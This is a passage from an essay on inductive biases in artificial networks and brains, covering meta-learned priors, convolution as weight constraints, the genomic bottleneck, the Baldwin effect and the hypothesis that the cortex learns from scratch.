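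McCoy and Griffiths drew artificial languages from this prior and used MAML to meta-train an LSTM on them for 25,000 rounds, with each language as one task. They tested the LSTM on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi used. It learned from small samples about as well as the symbolic model did and far better than an LSTM with ordinary initial weights. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same method to concepts, and Bencomo and colleagues took their concept-learning task from it.

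Calling the result a prior has some theoretical support. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the initial weights that MAML finds as a learned prior, based on a proof that MAML can be equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference. But Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz point out in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that this proof doesn't guarantee that the network acquires the particular prior that generated its training tasks.

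To test whether a network absorbs the prior behind its tasks, they meta-trained LSTMs on a set of 5,000 artificial languages, sampling mostly simple languages for some networks and mostly complex ones for others. If so, the second group should have generalized worse, but there was no clear difference. They then meta-trained networks on a single language, shuffling its symbols between rounds. In one such language, every string had equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, such as aabbcc. Meta-training on a language like this helped with other languages at least as much as meta-training on all 5,000.

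Goodale and colleagues conclude that the initial weights contain mechanisms, such as a counter, that the network can use in a new language. When they repeated the experiment with GRUs, which resemble LSTMs but can't count in the same way, meta-training didn't help. They did not look inside the LSTMs for a counter, so the evidence for it is indirect. If they are right, this helps explain why different parts of a network aren't fully interchangeable, since initial weights can only hold a mechanism that the architecture can run.

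In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object to the word "prior". A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns. McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM starts from a favorable point, and training then only fits it to the data. The LSTM made just 6 to 15 passes through training sets of 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues let it continue for about 55 passes, it began to overfit. Its error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new ones rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

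They also tested how well the LSTM could count. In one language, every string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a learner that has learned the rule can predict exactly where each string ends. Yang and Piantadosi's model learned this rule perfectly. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the LSTM got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers only the 25 most common strings. But it could not correctly predict the end of any string with more than 38 a's.

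These findings count against the claim that the network behaves like the Bayesian model, but they don't show that its initial weights carry no bias. When Well and colleagues trained the LSTM on only ten strings, none with more than four a's, it correctly predicted the end of a string with 51. We would also expect the overfitting if a preferential bias existed only in the initial weights, because every further update can move the network away from them. The number of updates, a hyperparameter, is then part of the bias.

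Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes McCoy and Griffiths's finding that such weights also help a network learn English. If correct, that finding would be the more important result for theories of how children learn language.

### Convolution as a constraint on weights

A convolutional network can be written as a fully connected network whose weights obey certain rules, so the two can be compared directly. For example, a filter with two weights, a and b, might slide along an image with four pixels in a row. The filter fits in three places, so there are three units. The table shows the weight from each pixel to each unit.

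| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | a | b | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | a | b |

A fully connected layer of this size has 12 weights, each free to take any value. Convolution imposes two constraints on them. Locality sets six of the weights to 0, so each unit responds only to neighboring pixels. Weight sharing limits the other six to two values, which are the same for every unit.

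If a fully connected layer starts with exactly these values and its weights can change independently, it first computes the same thing as the convolutional layer, but the two diverge as soon as they learn. In the convolutional layer, as in the tied learner, every copy of a weight changes by the sum of the changes from all positions. In the fully connected layer, each copy changes only in response to its own pixel and unit, and the zeros also start to change.

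Separate learning rates could preserve locality, because a rate of 0 on the six zero weights would keep them at 0. But no choice of rates can maintain weight sharing while the filter is still learning. A learning rate only scales a weight's own change, and sharing requires each copy to receive the changes from the other positions too. Freezing u₁ and u₂ worked in the earlier example because the architecture already passed both inputs through the single weight v.

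d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a three-layer convolutional network and saved copies of it at various stages, including one from before training. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network, removed the constraints and continued training.

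The convolutional network reached about 72 percent accuracy, and an ordinary fully connected network reached 57.5 percent. A fully connected copy of the convolutional network, made before training, reached 62.5 percent. The copy differed from the ordinary fully connected network only in its initial weights, which were random filters arranged in the convolutional pattern and contained no information about photographs. This arrangement alone closed about a third of the gap, so it is another case of initial weights carrying a bias without content.

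Copies that kept the constraints for about 20 passes through the data and then lost them did slightly better than the network that kept them throughout. Some of that gain might come from the extra training, which used a lower learning rate. Still, the result suggests that convolution helps most early in training, by leading the network to a region of good solutions that ordinary training of a fully connected network misses. The copies mostly stayed in that region after losing the constraints. By d'Ascoli and colleagues' measure, the weights that had started at 0 never made up more than 8 percent of the total size of the weights, compared with about 97 percent in the ordinary fully connected network.

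Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, separated the two constraints mathematically. To isolate weight sharing, they compared a convolutional network with one that has the same local connections but a separate filter for each position. Both were trained to imitate a third convolutional network and saw a new random input at every step. When the inputs at different positions are unrelated, the two networks follow exactly the same learning path, but the one with separate filters needs P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions. Locality also reduces the number of examples needed, but by a smaller factor. If each position has D features and D is large, the number of examples needed is proportional to D for a filter of the right width and to D log D for one that is too wide.

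In real photographs, however, neighboring positions are correlated, and Mori and Weber find that this can reduce the advantage of sharing filters. If the training labels are noisy and both networks use the same small learning rate, the network with separate filters ends up with the lower error. If each network uses the best learning rate for the length of its training, separate filters do better in short runs but worse in long ones. The value of sharing filters therefore depends partly on a hyperparameter, the learning rate.

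Brains have no obvious way to share weights, but their learning process might produce a similar result. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) considers two ways to make a network's separate local filters nearly identical. One is to show the network every image in many shifted positions, which takes a lot of computation and is unrealistic for animals, who see any one image in only a few positions. The other is to add sideways connections between the units and a "sleep phase" during training, in which the units even out their weights. The second method needs no additional images, and it moves much of the bias from the architecture into the learning rule.

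## How much can a genome specify?

An engineer can store a network's initial weights in a file of any size, but an animal inherits most of its starting structure through its genome, which can hold only a limited amount of information. We can estimate that limit and compare it with the information needed to describe a brain's wiring.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. In Zador's round figures, the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list of the target of every synapse would need

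10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Other assumptions shrink the gap but don't close it. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, so a code that ignored it would need only about 28 bits per synapse. The list would still be about 450,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* discusses a very conservative estimate of one bit per synapse, and even that is about 16,000 times too much. All these comparisons generously assume that every base pair helps to wire the brain.

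Elman made the same argument using 1976 estimates of 5 × 10²⁸ bits for the adult human body and 10⁹ bits for the genome. The body estimate covers the type, position and connections of each of the body's 100 trillion cells, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits per cell. Zador's method needs only 37,000 bits for the connections of a neuron with a thousand synapses, so the older figures make the mismatch look far bigger than it is for wiring alone.

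A small enough animal's genome, by contrast, has room for a全 table of its neural connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Shuvaev and colleagues put the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, which is over 2,000 times what the table needs.

### What the count rules out

A genome of 6.2 billion bits has at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion possible versions. Chance aside, these can produce at most that many wiring plans in a given environment. There are vastly more ways to arrange 10¹⁴ synapses, so genomes of this size can specify only a tiny fraction of them. A genome therefore can't list an arbitrary set of connections for the whole brain.

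A genome's limited size doesn't rule out a huge network with regular wiring. Zador points out that a single rule, connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbors, specifies a grid of any size. A rule can also be statistical, such as connecting each neuron to about 10 percent of those nearby, which leaves the individual connections to chance. A short instruction can even lead to a very skilled network. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction fits in one sentence, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of searching, and in an animal much of that searching would be learning.

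The count also leaves room for small amounts of specific content. A circuit with a thousand individually specified connections would take 37,000 bits, or about six millionths of the genome. This shows only that the genome is large enough to specify such circuits, not that it does.

The count therefore supports only part of Elman's case against representational nativism about language. It is decisive only if the innate content needs a very large number of arbitrary connections. Arguing against a small innate language circuit, or a larger one with regular wiring, requires other evidence, such as the experiments with transplanted and rewired cortex.

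### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Evolved instructions for wiring a brain must be compact enough to fit in the genome, and Zador suggests that this limit may be an advantage. A learner with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to overfit its data, and a small genome might limit evolution in the same way, favoring wiring rules that work in many situations. The quite similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex may be an example.

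Zador also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been much larger, and its small size may be useful. This is weak evidence that the small size is useful, because a longer genome doesn't necessarily contain more usable information. The bottleneck would also remain if the human genome were 40 times as large, because it would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

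Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, built the bottleneck into artificial networks. A large "p-network" (for phenotype) performs the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) generates its weights. Each unit in the p-network has a binary label, loosely modeled on the molecules that mark different neurons. The g-network receives the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole set of weights. Training repeats three steps:

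1. Train the p-network briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Give the p-network the weights that the g-network generates, and start again.

After 500 rounds, they tested the generated p-networks without further training. The compression ratio in the table is the p-network's parameter count divided by the g-network's.

| Task | p-network parameters | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
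|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy before training fell to 10 percent, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that a suitable range of weights is a helpful bias even without any content.

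On CIFAR-10, the generated network started with higher accuracy than a network with random weights, but then improved no faster than the random network would after reaching the same accuracy. MAML can do almost the opposite, finding initial weights that perform badly but let the network learn quickly.

The generated weights transferred to some new tasks but not others. Networks that started with weights generated for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started with random weights. Weights generated for CIFAR-10 cut the training needed to recognize house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the trained CIFAR-10 weights worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the generated weights did better than the copied ones, reaching 50 percent accuracy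 in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers apparently contained features that are useful for many images, while the last ones were specific to the original categories.

The method also worked on tasks with rewards. In the video game BeamRider, compression of up to about 3,500-fold barely reduced performance before training. In another task, a simulated cheetah was rewarded for running forward. Agents that started with random weights often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while those with generated weights ran normally, even though the compression was only 4.9-fold. The compressed agents also adapted faster to 50 percent stronger gravity than agents that started with uncompressed trained weights. In this task, the bottleneck seems to have discouraged odd solutions that depended on the details of one environment, as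 Zador hoped.

Even the 3,500-fold compression in the experiments is far below the 600,000-fold that a brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the labels lengthen only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a small g-network can in principle generate a very large p-network. The large network might still perform poorly. The training is also Lamarckian, meaning that traits acquired during life are inherited, because the trained weights directly shape the next version of the g-network. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. They have shown that some skilled networks have compact descriptions, but not that natural selection could find those descriptions.

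### Selecting for the ability to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed the Lamarckian step. In their method, "evolutionary conditioning", each network in a population trains briefly on a task and is then scored on its performance. The best three become parents. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes, so learning affects which networks reproduce but not the weights they pass on.

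One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training succeeded every time, as did an ordinary genetic algorithm, which selects networks without training them. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, the networks kept the pole balanced for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. Yet they pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would explain.

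In the other task, networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with about 1,600 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, but the evolved networks separated all the categories at the same time.

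*eLife*, which published the preprint in August 2026, called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. Reviewers objected that offspring inherit every weight, so there is no genomic bottleneck, and that the method closely resembles earlier work, including MAML. They also questioned the use of a single task, because evolution would prepare an animal for many, and one reviewer asked how much of the effect is due to selection.

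Accumulated random changes might explain some of the improvement in the second task, because larger initial weights can speed up learning by themselves. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, these changes alone would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63, roughly ten times their original spread. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen parents would test this explanation.

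### Why leave anything to learning?

Because skill at birth is useful, we might expect selection to wire in everything. Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. One has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. In a simple simulation by Shuvaev and colleagues, it took several dozen generations for individuals with high innate performance to completely replace those that had to learn everything. They note that this model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

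Animals learn partly because their environments vary. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. They also learn because the genome is limited in size. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes genes as setting coarse features of a nervous system, which experience then refines using more information than the genes could hold.

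*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a model in which selection leaves some connections to learning, even though the environment never changes and the genome has room to specify them all. Each organism has 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Getting 19 right is no better than getting none right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it incorrectly, and ? leaves it to learning. The organism learns by guessing all its undecided connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if the whole arrangement is correct.

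Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the remaining details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gene starts as 1, 0 or ? with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. An organism that succeeds on guess number i has fitness

1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000,

so fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that is born with every connection correct. An organism's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness.

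Without learning, evolution would have to find one combination out of 2²⁰, or about a million, with no sign that it was getting closer. With learning, an organism can succeed as long as it has no 0s. At the start, only about 3 organisms in 1,000 meet this condition (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003), and most of those are unlikely to succeed because they have too many undecided connections. The table gives Harvey's figures for the expected fitness of organisms with no 0s.

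| Undecided connections | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 4 | 19.70 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 14 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

An organism with 8 undecided connections succeeds sooner, on average, than one with 12, so it has more offspring. The offspring inherit its 1s and question marks but not the settings it learned. Over the generations, genes that set connections correctly become more common, and organisms are born with part of what their ancestors had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. No information passes from what an organism learned to its genes, so the effect is not Lamarckian, although it can look that way.

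The 0s disappear within about 20 generations. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the genes in the original simulation then settle at roughly 45 percent question marks and 55 percent 1s. Selection doesn't replace every question mark with a 1 because the last few connections are easy to learn. Four undecided connections have only 16 possible settings, so an organism usually finds the right one early in its 1,000 guesses. Wiring in all four would raise its expected fitness by only 1.5 percent.

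Harvey found two further causes. Within about ten generations of the first organism's success, half or more of the population's genes typically come from that organism, and its question marks spread along with its 1s. Chance differences in which organisms reproduce can then eliminate the 1s at a particular position. In Harvey's 20 runs, between 6 and 20 percent of genes were still question marks after 500 generations, well below the original 45 percent. In 19 of those runs, at least one gene had become a question mark in every organism, and only a mutation could have brought back the 1.

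Cooperation can also weaken selection in this way. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct form. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly, because groups at that level already succeeded 97 percent of the time.

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that mating would break up a correct set of genes before it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, show that this argument is wrong. A correct organism is 20 times as likely as any other to be chosen as a parent. When it mates with a random partner, the offspring has the full set about one time in 19, so the number of correct organisms tends to grow.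 In simulations with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the correct set took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With about 10,000 organisms, it was almost certain to take over eventually.

Santos and colleagues also argue that the original numbers were unusually favorable. An average organism starts with 10 undecided connections, which have 1,024 possible settings, and it gets 1,000 guesses. With 30 connections and the same number of guesses, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. Learning helped a lot in the original setup, where most populations of 1,000 failed without it, but it wasn't essential. Santos and colleagues find no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature.

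The model also gives every connection its own gene, but the human genome has too few bits to do this for a human brain. Hinton and Nowlan argue that learning would still help if each gene affected many connections. But selection can wire in part of a learned skill only if some mutation produces that part directly, and it is far from obvious that such mutations exist for everything an animal can learn. Selection can also favor faster learning without wiring in the result. Grimmer models the Baldwin effect this way, as a pressure to learn quickly enough to survive childhood.

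Hinton and Nowlan also note in a footnote that an organism must be able to recognize success, or at least improvement, before learning can guide evolution, since it stops guessing when it finds the right arrangement. In the terms used for artificial networks, the training signal must already exist. They suggest that some traits now specified genetically may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to achieve.

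## What does it mean to say that the cortex learns from scratch?

The organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's model are born with some connections already correct and have to learn the rest. Steven Byrnes divides the brain in a similar way, but by whole regions instead of individual connections. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that over 90 percent of the human brain by volume is useless until it learns, while the rest works from the start.

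The cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. Byrnes uses "cortex" broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, which is involved in fear. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, adds about 10 percent. The hypothalamus and brainstem don't learn from scratch. Byrnes groups them with a few smaller structures as the "steering subsystem". The essay originally said that 96 percent of the brain learns from scratch, but in July 2024 Byrnes lowered the figure by excluding the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, which receives much of the striatum's output.

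Byrnes counts a region as learning from scratch if its output signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Learning can begin in the womb, so such a region may already be somewhat useful at birth. The hippocampus is the easiest case to accept, because the ability to recall memories doesn't help an animal that has none yet. Byrnes suggests that the whole cortex is a memory system in this sense, though a far more elaborate one.

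### What the hypothesis allows

Byrnes allows such a cortex four kinds of innate ingredient: learning algorithms, inference algorithms (the rules for turning input into output), a neural architecture and hyperparameters. None of these has to be simple. Byrnes writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still qualify. A learning algorithm determines how a region will change, but the test is about what the region does before it has changed. The tied and untied learners from the two-weight example have different architectures, but both output 0 until they get some data, and 50,000 learners with different learning rules could do the same. Byrnes doesn't think the cortex is like this, but such a cortex would learn from scratch despite being very far from a blank slate.

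The hypothesis also doesn't favor nurture over nature. The steering subsystem can produce innate behavior by itself. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. A region can also learn from scratch without learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but can't produce either. A learning region could try out sounds until the brainstem detected a good song. A bird raised alone would then sing the normal song of its species, and the early ethologists would have called the song innate, even though the region that produces it started out useless.

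Not every lasting change in the brain counts as learning from scratch. When a mouse keeps winning fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus changes and makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. The circuit has a function from the start, and experience adjusts one setting.

A harder problem is that Byrnes describes the hypothesis in two ways that don't always agree. One is the test of useless outputs, and the other is that these regions are "initialized from random weights", or something equivalent. Meta-learning can produce weights that fit the first description but not the second. For example, MAML can find initial weights that give wrong answers on every task but good ones after a single update, and such weights are far from random. The table applies both descriptions to some things a cortex might have before it learns.

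| What the cortex has before learning | Are its outputs useless? | Are its weights as good as random? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of learning rules, random weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights that give useless outputs but make learning fast | Yes | No |
| A circuit that detects faces and turns the eyes toward them | No | No |
| The same circuit, not yet connected to anything that moves the eyes | Yes, until the connection forms | No |

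Byrnes seems to need the test of outputs, which is the definition the essay gives. But the evidence does not all bear on the same description.

### What produces a newborn's behavior?

If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce whatever useful behavior a newborn has. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the brainstem produces it. Their best evidence comes from the primary motor cortex, which in adults sends commands to the muscles. A rat's motor cortex has connections to the spinal cord within days of birth, but stimulating it electrically doesn't produce movement until about day 25. At 20 days its neurons still fire only after a movement, so they are sensing the movement and can't be causing it. By contrast, stimulating a nucleus in the midbrain already produces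 movement in one-week-old rats. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation produced movement at only 5 percent of sites in the motor cortex, compared with about 67 percent at 81 to 90 days.

Nobody can run this experiment on human infants, but strokes give indirect evidence. A stroke in the cortex often paralyzes an adult at once, but a similar stroke around birth typically causes no detectable motor disability until at least six months later.

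These findings fit the prediction that the newborn cortex doesn't drive behavior. They don't show that it contains nothing useful, because a cortex that can't yet control movement will look useless whatever its weights are, like the unconnected face circuit in the table. By the time the cortex can control movement, the infant has had months to learn. Byrnes points out that even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. A skill that depends on the cortex and first appears at six months might therefore be learned, or it might have been already in place but not yet connected.

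Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) read the human evidence differently in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*. Brain imaging of infants aged six months or younger shows activity in all the major cortical networks known from adults, including those for language and attention. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cortex's influence on behavior starts weak and grows steadily over the first year. They admit that this goes well beyond the data, and they think the same of the view they criticize.

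Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Infant action and cognition*, reply that rats, cats and macaques go through a stage of development when stimulating the motor cortex produces no movement. Judging by when humans reach the equivalent stage, they think the human motor cortex is unlikely to influence movement before six months. But they found no stimulation studies of eye movements in infants of any species. This is a serious gap, since most research on infant cognition measures where babies look.

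Much of this dispute doesn't bear on Byrnes's hypothesis. Adult-like networks are evidence of innate architecture, which the hypothesis allows, and an area can receive speech before it has learned anything about speech. The strength of the cortex's early influence on behavior matters more. If the cortex already guided a newborn's gaze in a useful way, and learning in the womb could not explain it, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

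It is also hard to establish what newborns can do. Many researchers have reported that babies stick out their tongues to imitate an adult, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. According to *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, most of the more than 20 commentaries on one critical review agreed that the evidence for newborn imitation is unreliable. However, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, analyzed the movements of 42 newborns frame by frame and found that they imitated finger gestures and head movements as well as tongue protrusion. A general tendency to stick out the tongue when interested wouldn't explain the finger gestures. Even if newborns do imitate, the brainstem, rather than the cortex, might be responsible.

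### Does every part of the cortex work the same way?

"Cortical uniformity" is the idea that all parts of the cortex run more or less the same algorithm. Byrnes accepts it with qualifications. Most of the human cortex has six layers, but some parts have only three, and areas also differ in their cells and long-range connections. Byrnes regards these as differences in architecture and hyperparameters, partly because the transition from three-layered to six-layered cortex is gradual. A designer can shrink some of a network's layers little by little and still have a working learner at every step, but two unrelated algorithms would not normally have a series of useful intermediate forms between them.

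The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement and language. If each area runs much the same algorithm, something else must make the areas different, and Byrnes argues that learning is the only plausible candidate. Transformers show that learning can produce such differences, because the same design can generate text, images, music or robot commands, depending on its training.

Uniformity makes learning from scratch more plausible but doesn't imply it, because uniformity is a claim about learning rules and architecture, not initial weights. Two areas could run the same algorithm and start with different useful weights, just as Shuvaev and colleagues started networks with weights generated for digits or for photographs.

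The way the cortex develops gives some support to the idea that it starts out uniform. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the early cortex as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of chemical signals then mark out regions, and neural activity helps to form the finer structures within each region.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports the best-known test of how far input shapes a cortical area. Surgery on ferrets a day after birth caused nerve fibers from their eyes to grow into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. When the animals were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines of particular orientations as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex do. Cells with similar preferences also lay close together, but the map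 was less orderly. It had 1.1 "pinwheels", points around which cells are arranged by preferred orientation, per square millimeter, compared with about 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

In a companion experiment, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds (*Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, 2000). The ferrets could recognize lights mainly through the rewired pathway, and lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed their auditory cortex.

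Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the cortex can ever take on just any function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so nothing shows that they used their new orientation map. The auditory and visual areas also start with similar circuits, and it is unknown whether the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, could have done the same. Makin and Krakauer add that infants often recover poorly from strokes around birth, which we wouldn't expect if healthy cortex could easily take over any lost function.

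This is a good argument against the idea that cortical areas are interchangeable, but it hardly affects Byrnes's version of uniformity, in which areas differ in architecture and hyperparameters. Makin and Krakauer even favor the explanation that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get.

The ferret experiment is weaker evidence about initial weights. When the target of the two-weight task changed, ordinary training moved the preset learner to new weights. The auditory cortex might likewise have started with synapses useful for hearing and then lost them. The experiment shows that the auditory cortex's learning rule and local circuits can process visual input, and that any preset content was not fixed. Experiments in which transplanted cortex takes on a function suited to its new location have the same limitation.

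### Random wiring

Another of Byrnes's arguments does concern the initial weights. In several places the brain seems to mix its inputs in a huge number of random ways before learning from them. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because it can give similar inputs very different effects. Five patterns might all activate the same 30 input lines with slightly different strengths, but after the mixing each could activate a different set of cells. A later layer can then learn which cells are useful and ignore the others. This gives some of the benefit of an extra trainable layer without the need to send errors back through it.

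Tiny neurons called granule cells are thought to do this in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and one layer of many cortical areas. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. Fruit flies have similar cells, called Kenyon cells, in the mushroom body.

If the mixing is random, each animal's cells carry different combinations of signals. A circuit fixed in advance could not use them, just as it could not reliably connect to the face-selective units in Baek and colleagues' random networks. The region that receives the signals would have to learn from scratch, even if natural selection strongly favored a head start.

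The evidence for randomness is strongest in flies, where genetically identical individuals have differently connected Kenyon cells. Byrnes's argument for randomness in the human cerebellum relies partly on the size of the genome. Storing even one bit of wiring information for each of the 50 billion granule cells would take about eight times the genome's capacity. But this calculation, like the same one for the whole brain, only shows that the genome can't contain an arbitrary list of connections. Byrnes claims randomness only at a small scale, among neighboring cells and inputs, and isn't certain of it in vertebrates.

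### Could the starting weights carry a bias?

Jan, the reader who raised convolutional networks in the essay's comments in 2022, also doubted that the cortex starts with random weights. Jan asked why evolution wouldn't set up the visual cortex to detect edges, since they have been around for as long as eyes have. Byrnes answered that random wiring would make this impossible.

Jan was willing to concede that the cerebellum and the fly's mushroom body learn from scratch, but not that the cortex does, for several reasons. The motor cortex lacks the layer of granule cells that Byrnes's argument needs. Elsewhere in the cortex, cells in that layer lie in orderly maps, so neighboring cells respond to similar things. Even if a cell in the next layer connects at random to cells in one small neighborhood, it gets roughly predictable information, which evolution could exploit. The connections between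 those layers also aren't random in a mature brain, though Jan allowed that they might start out random and be organized by learning. Jan also mentioned orientation-selective cells in animals that had never seen anything, which raises the separate question of whether spontaneous activity in the eye counts as experience.

The point about maps is strong because local randomness prevents evolution from using a cell's exact identity, but not its approximate position. It is unclear how much useful content could be built on approximate positions.

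Jan agreed that learning from scratch is compatible with inductive bias, because all the bias could be in the learning rule and the architecture. But Jan saw no reason to assume that the weights have none, and cited evidence that neurons descended from the same parent cell may have related connections. Byrnes doesn't need that assumption under the test of useless outputs. The network that began with u₁ = u₂ = 1 and v = 0 had a bias in its weights, yet its output was 0 whatever the input. A cortex could start with many biases of this kind and still learn from scratch. Jan's doubts count against the claim about random weights, but they would refute the whole hypothesis only if the weights also made some output useful.

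Byrnes had also rephrased the question in the first reply to Jan, asking whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. Jan thought it might, and that such a program could end up working much like a brain, perhaps after longer training. Jan doubted that it would strictly need what evolution had put into the cortex. Jan also withdrew an earlier claim that learning from scratch is computationally intractable, but still thought that an animal doesn't have time to learn everything that way. The two still disagreed about animals, though they had come close to agreeing about what a machine could do.

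### O'Reilly's account of cortical learning

A cortex that learns from scratch needs a powerful learning rule. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the six-layered cortex must approximate backpropagation, because no other method has produced such capable networks. Many researchers doubt that neurons could do this. O'Reilly's answer is that the brain can represent an error as a change in activity over time, so it doesn't need a separate set of neurons to carry errors. Each cycle takes about 200 milliseconds:

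1. The cortex predicts what will happen next. Many fairly weak connections carry the prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus.
2. A few very strong connections from lower cortical areas then fire in a burst, which makes the same pulvinar cells represent what actually happened.
3. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex, where two-way connections spread the change through the areas that made the prediction.
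4. A synapse strengthens if activity rose between prediction and outcome, and weakens if it fell.

For example, if a neuron's activity is 0.4 during the prediction and 0.7 when the outcome arrives, the error signal is +0.3. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes in the synapse compute this difference. Both respond to calcium, but one responds faster and so reflects the outcome, while the slower one still reflects the prediction.

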